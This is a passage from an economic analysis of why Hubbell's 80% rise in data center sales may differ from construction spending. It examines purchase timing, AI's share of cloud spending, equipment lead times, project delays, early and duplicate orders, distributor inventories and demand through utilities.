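Even in perfect statistics, growth in construction spending would differ for a time from growth in Hubbell's connector sales when the pace of construction changes, because builders buy connectors late. Construction spending includes a project's costs month by month, starting with the groundwork. Hubbell's connector sales from the same project come almost all at once, when crews fit out the server halls. If construction grew at a constant rate for years, spending and connector sales would both grow at that rate.

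As a simplified example, suppose every data center takes six quarters to build, spending is equal in each quarter, and the builder buys the connectors in the last one. The number of projects started each quarter has long been constant, then doubles and stays at the new level. With both series set at 100 before the change, they develop like this:

| Quarter after starts double | Construction spending | Growth from a year earlier | Connector purchases | Growth from a year earlier |
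|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117 | 17% | 100 | 0% |
| 4 | 167 | 67% | 100 | 0% |
| 6 | 200 | 50% | 200 | 100% |
| 8 | 200 | 20% | 200 | 100% |
| 9 | 200 | 9% | 200 | 100% |
| 10 | 200 | 0% | 200 | 0% |

In the fourth quarter after the change, connector sales alone would show no boom. In the ninth, they are still twice as high as a year earlier, while construction spending has nearly stopped growing. Both result from the same doubling. Real projects take different lengths of time and rarely all begin together, so the actual pattern would be much smoother, but the error would be in the same direction.

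Construction spending therefore needn't have risen 80% in the same months as Hubbell's sales, and a smaller rise wouldn't prove that Hubbell had gained market share. A connector supplier's sales are also a poor early warning of a slowdown. If builders began fewer projects in late 2026, Hubbell's sales could keep growing for several quarters.

Servers, like connectors, arrive at the end of a project. Microsoft's 94% growth in spending on short-lived assets, which include servers, is therefore a closer match in timing to Hubbell's 80% sales growth than Microsoft's 30% growth in total spending. The match is imperfect because the 94% includes higher memory prices, and some of the spending replaces old servers in halls that already have power. A replacement server can often use the existing connectors, unless the new rack draws much more power than the old one.

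Alphabet and Amazon report capital expenditure in the quarter they pay it, but a buyer may pay a deposit long before delivery or settle the bill weeks afterwards. The builder can therefore pay for an order in one quarter, Hubbell can book the sale in another, and an electrician can install the part in a third.

### How much of the spending is for AI

No official series separates AI data centers from others. The Census Bureau puts all data centers in one category, whatever their servers do, and a wiring device index covers plugs for a bank's computers as well as those for AI racks. Hubbell's reported 80% rise also covers data centers of every kind.

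The cloud companies give slightly more detail about AI's share of their spending. Amazon says that the $94.8 billion rise in its twelve-month purchases "primarily reflects investments in artificial intelligence". If "primarily" means more than half, at least $47 billion of the increase was for AI, equal to 22% of Amazon's total purchases in that period. The true share is probably much higher, because the company was already spending heavily on AI a year earlier. D'Innocenzio says the $220 billion planned for 2026 is largely for AI data centers, but gives no exact share.

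Microsoft's split of its spending into short-lived and long-lived assets doesn't show how much is for AI. Graphics processors are mostly for AI, but the short-lived assets also include ordinary processors, memory and storage, and Microsoft's buildings may house all of this equipment. Directions on Microsoft reported a year earlier that the spending on processors also supported general demand for the Azure cloud platform and Microsoft's own applications.

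AI and ordinary data center spending are also becoming harder to separate in principle. Jassy argued on the October call that customers who run AI models on Amazon's cloud also use more of its ordinary computing, storage and networking, as 鲍 reports. A hall of ordinary servers may exist only because AI programs need somewhere to keep their data. An accountant could count that hall as AI or ordinary spending, and Hubbell would sell much the same grounding connectors and conduit fittings for it either way.

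## Delivery times, shortages and delayed projects

A manufacturer whose factory is full can't sell more when demand rises, so orders pile up and customers wait. If the company later adds a production line, its sales jump as it fills the old orders, even if demand has stopped growing. Hubbell added capacity during 2026, so some of the 80% rise could come from orders it was unable to fill sooner.

### Sales from a full factory

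Suppose a factory can make $100 million of power skids a quarter and has long received orders for exactly that amount. At the start of year 2, orders rise to $120 million a quarter and stay there. A year later, the company expands the factory, which can then make $150 million a quarter. If every customer waits, sales develop like this:

| Quarter | New orders | Sales | Sales growth from a year earlier | Overdue orders at the end |
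|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 2, first | $120 million | $100 million | 0% | $20 million |
| Year 2, fourth | $120 million | $100 million | 0% | $80 million |
| Year 3, first | $120 million | $150 million | 50% | $50 million |
| Year 3, second | $120 million | $150 million | 50% | $20 million |
| Year 3, third | $120 million | $140 million | 40% | none |
| Year 3, fourth | $120 million | $120 million | 20% | none |
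| Year 4, first | $120 million | $120 million | −20% | none |

Demand rose only once, by 20%, yet sales growth goes from zero to 50% and then to −20%.

At Hubbell this applies mainly to skids. Components probably produced most of its data center growth, so a release of old orders can explain only a small part of the 80% rise.

Utility Solutions looks more like year 2 of the example. In July 2026, Hubbell said the segment's book-to-bill ratio had been about 1.2 in the first half of the year and that some orders were already for 2027. The segment sells a little under $2 billion in six months, so its orders exceeded its sales by nearly $400 million, or about five weeks of sales. In the third quarter its sales grew only 5% organically, partly because of the meter shortage and the late substation capacity. Sales therefore understated demand, though not necessarily by the full $400 million, since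 a utility may order in 2026 for a substation it plans to build in 2027.

### Transformers and switchgear

The most widely quoted lead times come from the research firm Wood Mackenzie, which surveys the orders of utilities and project developers. According to the firm's *Mind the gap*, buyers in the second quarter of 2025 waited an average of 128 weeks for a power transformer, the large type used in substations, and 143 weeks for a generator step-up transformer, which raises a power plant's output to grid voltage. The average wait for switchgear was 44 weeks.

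These numbers still appear in articles a year later. *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* (The Next Web, mid-2026) says average lead times for large transformers are "now running near 128 weeks". *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, August 2026) gives the same average. Neither article is good evidence that waits stayed the same, because the figure exactly matches the 2025 survey.

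Newer figures cover different groups of equipment. In April 2026, Wood Mackenzie put the wait for critical components at 18 to 36 months, according to E&E News' *Data centers to triple US power equipment market to $65B*. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives lower minimum waits for transformers, and Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* (August 2026) gives an average wait for step-up transformers. Patel's *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion* (2026) includes an interview about bushings with the head of Trench Group, which makes high-voltage components.

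| Equipment | Second quarter of 2025 | Reports from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator step-up transformers | 143 weeks | more than three years on average (Business Report) |
| Power transformers | 128 weeks | more than 12 months for most, more than 24 for the largest (Rystad Energy); three to five years for the biggest (The Next Web) |
| Switchgear | 44 weeks | no free capacity through 2028 at some suppliers (The Next Web) |
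| High-voltage bushings | not given | two years (Patel) |
| Critical components as a group | not given | 18 to 36 months (E&E News) |

Waits for step-up transformers appear to have lengthened, since 143 weeks is two years and nine months. The evidence on power transformers is less clear, because the range of 18 to 36 months (78 to 156 weeks) includes the old average of 128 weeks. For switchgear, "some suppliers" may be the busiest ones, and the average buyer may still wait about a year. But none of the 2026 reports describes large equipment as easy to get.

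Wood Mackenzie also estimated that US supply would fall short of demand in 2025 by 30% for power transformers and by 10% for the smaller transformers used in local distribution. POWER's *Transformers in 2026* quotes Patrick Tarver, owner of the transformer brokerage Bolt Electrical, who says there is no shortage and that he can deliver a standard substation transformer 12 to 14 months after the customer approves the drawings. In his view, utilities wait so long because their lists of approved vendors exclude other suppliers.

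Tarver earns a commission on such sales, and his count leaves out the time engineers spend on the drawings. He may still be partly right, because a utility that insists on three familiar manufacturers has to wait for their backlogs to clear, even if other manufacturers have spare capacity. New factories may also ease the shortage. Rystad Energy expected manufacturers to add almost 200 gigavolt-amperes of transformer capacity in 2026, led by the United States.

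### Surveys of data center operators

The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and studies the industry, surveyed more than 400 owners and operators in September and October 2025. They reported fewer supply chain disruptions than at any time in the previous five years, according to the institute's *Supply chains show signs of stability, but delays persist* (2025). Even so, about half of the 64 North American respondents with building projects said that at least one had run late in the past year.

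They had become more worried by the following spring. In April and May, *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) asked operators how concerned their managers were about the next 12 months. Of the 537 who answered, 34% said "very concerned" about supply chain disruptions, eight percentage points more than in 2025. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because the autumn one asked about disruptions that had already happened. The increase in concern doesn't show that waits had become longer.

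Uptime's respondents also aren't typical of companies that build for AI. Most already run data centers with enough power for their near-term plans, and only 24% had any rack that draws 30 kilowatts or more, compared with 135 kilowatts for a GB300 rack. Foley & Lardner's *2026 Data Center Development Report* (2026) focuses more on new construction. The law firm surveyed more than 100 American executives and experts. Data center providers cited supply chain problems more often than any other obstacle, at 65%. Developers most often cited permits, and operators most often cited construction costs.

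### Whether connectors are scarce

Electrical distributors sell small parts every day, so they are better placed than operators to notice a shortage. The trade magazine tED and the investment bank Baird surveyed 23 US distributors, with combined annual revenue of more than $10 billion, about the second quarter of 2026. One respondent in tED's *NAED Distributors Report Strong Second Quarter Growth* said data centers were taking up factory capacity for conduit, wire and power distribution equipment, and that lead times for "standard" products were starting to rise. Another called transformers a major issue. A third complained that large data center projects got goods first and smaller customers had to wait.

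None of the published comments mentions plugs, receptacles or pin-and-sleeve connectors. Most of the 23 companies in the survey said delivery conditions in general had improved or stayed the same over the past year, tED magazine reported. Distributors in an earlier survey, covering the first quarter, did not expect unusual shortages (Electrical Marketing's *EW/VRP Distributor Business Conditions Survey Points to a Solid Start in 2026*), though one said standard construction materials were arriving late on jobs other than data centers.

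So the bottleneck is mainly large equipment, with some pressure on ordinary materials by mid-2026. This evidence is weaker than a measured lead time for connectors, because the 23 companies chose what to mention and 78% of them did no more than 15% of their business with data centers. But it fits how manufacturers make these products, since a large transformer takes special steel, custom engineering and production time at one of a few factories, while many companies mold and assemble plugs in large numbers.

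Even small parts can be scarce. A transformer can't go into service without bushings, and buyers of high-voltage bushings face a two-year wait. Hubbell makes bushings in its Utility Solutions segment. In Britain, manufacturers told the Electrical Distributors' Association that data center demand was lengthening lead times for lighting components. The association asked its members about this claim in EDA's *State of the Sector Survey Wholesalers Q3 2026* (2026).

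If connectors are fairly easy to get, Hubbell's sales of them should follow demand quite closely. Those sales still depend on scarce equipment such as transformers, because a hall without a transformer has no power for its racks. A builder waiting for a transformer may put off buying connectors, and Hubbell's sales would then lag behind the original construction schedule. Or the builder may finish the hall anyway so that it is ready when the transformer arrives, in which case Hubbell's sales would come ahead of the data center's opening.

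### Delayed data centers

Sightline Climate, a data firm that renamed itself Currence in 2026, tracks 777 planned data centers worldwide, each larger than 50 megawatts. In a March release, Sightline Climate (2026) said that developers had scheduled at least 16 gigawatts of capacity to open that year and that 30% to 50% of it was unlikely to open by then. Only five gigawatts were under construction, and the other 11 showed no sign of construction, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). A data center usually takes 12 to 18 months to build.

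Data center capacity could still grow rapidly in 2026 despite heavy delays. Nearly six gigawatts opened in 2025. If half of the 16 gigawatts due in 2026 were delayed, eight would open, a third more than the year before. If only 30% were delayed, about 11 would open, almost 90% more. Eight gigawatts looks more likely, since many of the projects had not started construction, and some of those would have to finish unusually fast to reach even that total. A Sightline analyst told Axios that 2026 was on track to beat the 2025 record, without saying by how much.

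In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported the same estimate from Currence, again with 16 gigawatts due and five under construction. Both figures are unlikely to have stayed the same for five months, so the article was probably repeating the earlier count rather than reporting a new one.

Delays are common in ordinary years too. Of 110 projects due in 2025, 26% ran late and developers quietly changed the opening dates of another 10%, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). The other 64% were on schedule. Goldman Sachs found that about 72% of data centers due within the next four quarters have historically opened on time. Its data come from Aterio, which combines permits and official announcements with satellite images, according to the American Public Power Association. If the same share is delayed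 every year, delays reduce the amount that opens but not its growth rate, because the amount that opens on time still doubles when the planned amount doubles.

Construction again lags far behind plans for 2027. IIR Energy, which tracks industrial projects, expected about 37 gigawatts to open in the United States, but Business Report noted that crews had not begun clearing land for about 20 of them by August 4, 2026. SynMax, a satellite data firm, estimated that projects take about 18 months from land clearing to completion, so it expected completions in the low 20s of gigawatts. That is far more than Sightline's worldwide total for 2025. The firms must be counting different things, so one firm's past figures can't be combined with another's forecast to calculate a growth rate. But if close to 20 gigawatts opens in 2027, builders would already have been buying connectors for some of it in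 the summer of 2026.

Missing equipment is only one cause of delay. Of the 170 operators who explained why their projects were late in Uptime's 2025 survey, more than 40% blamed manufacturing or equipment delays, and no more than a quarter blamed a lack of power. Goldman Sachs names supply chains and labor as the most common causes. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, adds local opposition, which has threatened even projects backed by large technology companies.

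The totals don't identify the buildings or the missing parts, and well-known cases often have other or mixed causes. In early 2026, Sightline's newsletter, Powerstack, reported that OpenAI and Oracle had discussed expanding a Texas site from 1.2 to 2 gigawatts with its developer, Crusoe, but dropped the plan after disputes over financing and repeated changes in OpenAI's forecasts of how much computing it needed. Winter weather had also damaged the site's liquid cooling and shut it down for a few days. Those 800 megawatts would look like any other unbuilt capacity in a list of planned projects, but the reported reasons didn't include a lack of transformers or switchgear.

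Microsoft is a less clear case. It partly blamed its low third-quarter spending on outside firms that delivered computing capacity late, but those firms could have lacked power equipment, chips or electricians. Even a well-documented case would show only that a missing transformer can delay a data center. Measuring how often this happens requires a survey, which relies on respondents' explanations, or a dataset, which relies on dates that developers chose to announce.

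### Early and duplicate orders

Long lead times encourage customers to order sooner, which makes lead times longer. Suppose manufacturers deliver 50 transformers a year and have 100 on order, so a new customer waits two years. If nervous customers place next year's orders now, the backlog grows to 150 and the wait to three years, even though nobody is using more transformers than before. A longer lead time may mean that demand has risen, that buyers are planning further ahead, or both.

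There is good evidence that buyers are ordering equipment early. Wood Mackenzie reported in 2025 that developers and utilities had to reserve production slots further in advance. According to Global Data Center Hub, Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines from GE Vernova about two years before it signed the contract to supply Microsoft with the electricity they will generate. The order counted as demand from the day Chevron placed it, before it had a customer for the electricity.

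Duplicate requests for power are better documented than duplicate orders for equipment. Goldman Sachs notes that developers often apply for power in several regions at once and build only at the best site. Business Report counts about 600 gigawatts of proposed US projects that are still looking for power, compared with 183 gigawatts that have signed construction or supply agreements. A developer could similarly order transformers from two manufacturers and cancel the slower order. But deposits make this expensive. Vertiv's customers, for example, had already paid billions of dollars in advance.

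Duplicate orders would distort order figures much more than sales figures, because an order canceled before delivery never counts as a sale. ABB's doubled data center orders could include some duplicates, but Hubbell's 80% is a rise in sales, so duplicates could inflate it only if customers accepted the extra equipment and stored it.

Utilities did this with another product in 2022 and 2023, when many of them stockpiled pole-top transformers, the gray cans that serve a few houses each. Demand then fell and lead times eased, according to Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US*. When customers stockpile, a manufacturer sells more than they use, then sells less while they use up the stock.

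### Stock at distributors

Hubbell's sales could likewise grow faster than data centers' use of its products if distributors built up stock. Suppose that data centers used $30 million of Hubbell's products a month in the third quarter of 2025, which matches the middle estimate of $90 million for the quarter. Suppose also that they bought all of it from distributors that kept two months' supply, or $60 million, in stock. If use rises 50% in a year, to $45 million a month, two months' supply becomes $90 million. If distributors add the extra $30 million of stock in a single quarter, Hubbell sells them $165 million of goods that quarter, 83% more than a year earlier. If they spread it evenly over four quarters, its sales rise 58%.

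The first version comes very close to the reported 80%, but it assumes that every distributor restocks in the same three months. Hubbell probably also sells skids directly to many builders, and nobody keeps a two-month supply of skids in stock. The second version is more realistic, and its effect is eight percentage points.

The limited evidence suggests there was no large buildup, at least early in the year. Vertical Research Partners, which ran the first-quarter distributor survey, asked about buying ahead of need and found little or none, according to Electrical Marketing. One respondent had more inventory than a year earlier but said it was for the busy season. Capozzoli also saw no unusual early buying in April.

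The second-quarter figures are harder to interpret. Distributors in the tED survey sold 10.1% more electrical goods in June than a year earlier, compared with 4.9% more in May. One distributor said prices would rise again at the start of the third quarter, which gave customers a reason to buy in June. However, June 2026 had one more weekday than June 2025, while May 2026 had one fewer than May 2025. Unless the survey adjusts for this, growth in sales per working day slowed from about 10% in May to 5% in June, even with a price increase coming. The survey also covers distributors' sales, not their purchases from manufacturers, so it can't show how much unsold stock they had.

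Neither survey covers July to September. A buildup of stock in those months would have raised Hubbell's sales, and weak orders from distributors in early 2027 might be the first sign of it.

### Demand through utilities

Data centers also increase Hubbell's sales to utilities, which the 80% figure probably leaves out. A new data center of several hundred megawatts may need its own substation, and the utility may have to strengthen the transmission lines that feed it.

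Wood Mackenzie expects US data centers to grow from about 24 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 to 110 in 2030, and to account for 68% of all growth in electricity demand over that period, according to the American Public Power Association. Utilities in some areas are also planning lines at 765 kilovolts, the highest voltage in use in the United States. Patel links the strain on high-voltage suppliers to both these lines and demand from large cloud companies.

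Suppliers' orders are consistent with this. Walton (2026) reported in *Grid equipment manufacturer ABB sees US orders rise 82%* that ABB's US orders rose by that amount in the third quarter of 2026, and that the company said utilities were still investing in repairing and extending the grid. The 82% figure covers all of ABB's American customers, including data centers that buy directly, so it doesn't measure utility demand alone.

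Utilities would be buying a lot of equipment even without data centers. POWER reports that about 55% of the distribution transformers in service are more than 33 years old and close to the end of their lives, and many lines need protection from storms. If half of the growth in a utility's orders came from rising electricity demand and half from replacement, and data centers caused 68% of the rise in demand, data centers would account for about a third of the growth in orders. The real split varies by utility, and Hubbell has not published one for its own orders.

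Some orders prompted by data centers could also prove premature. If a developer applies to two utilities for the same project, both may order substation parts for a data center that only one of them will serve.
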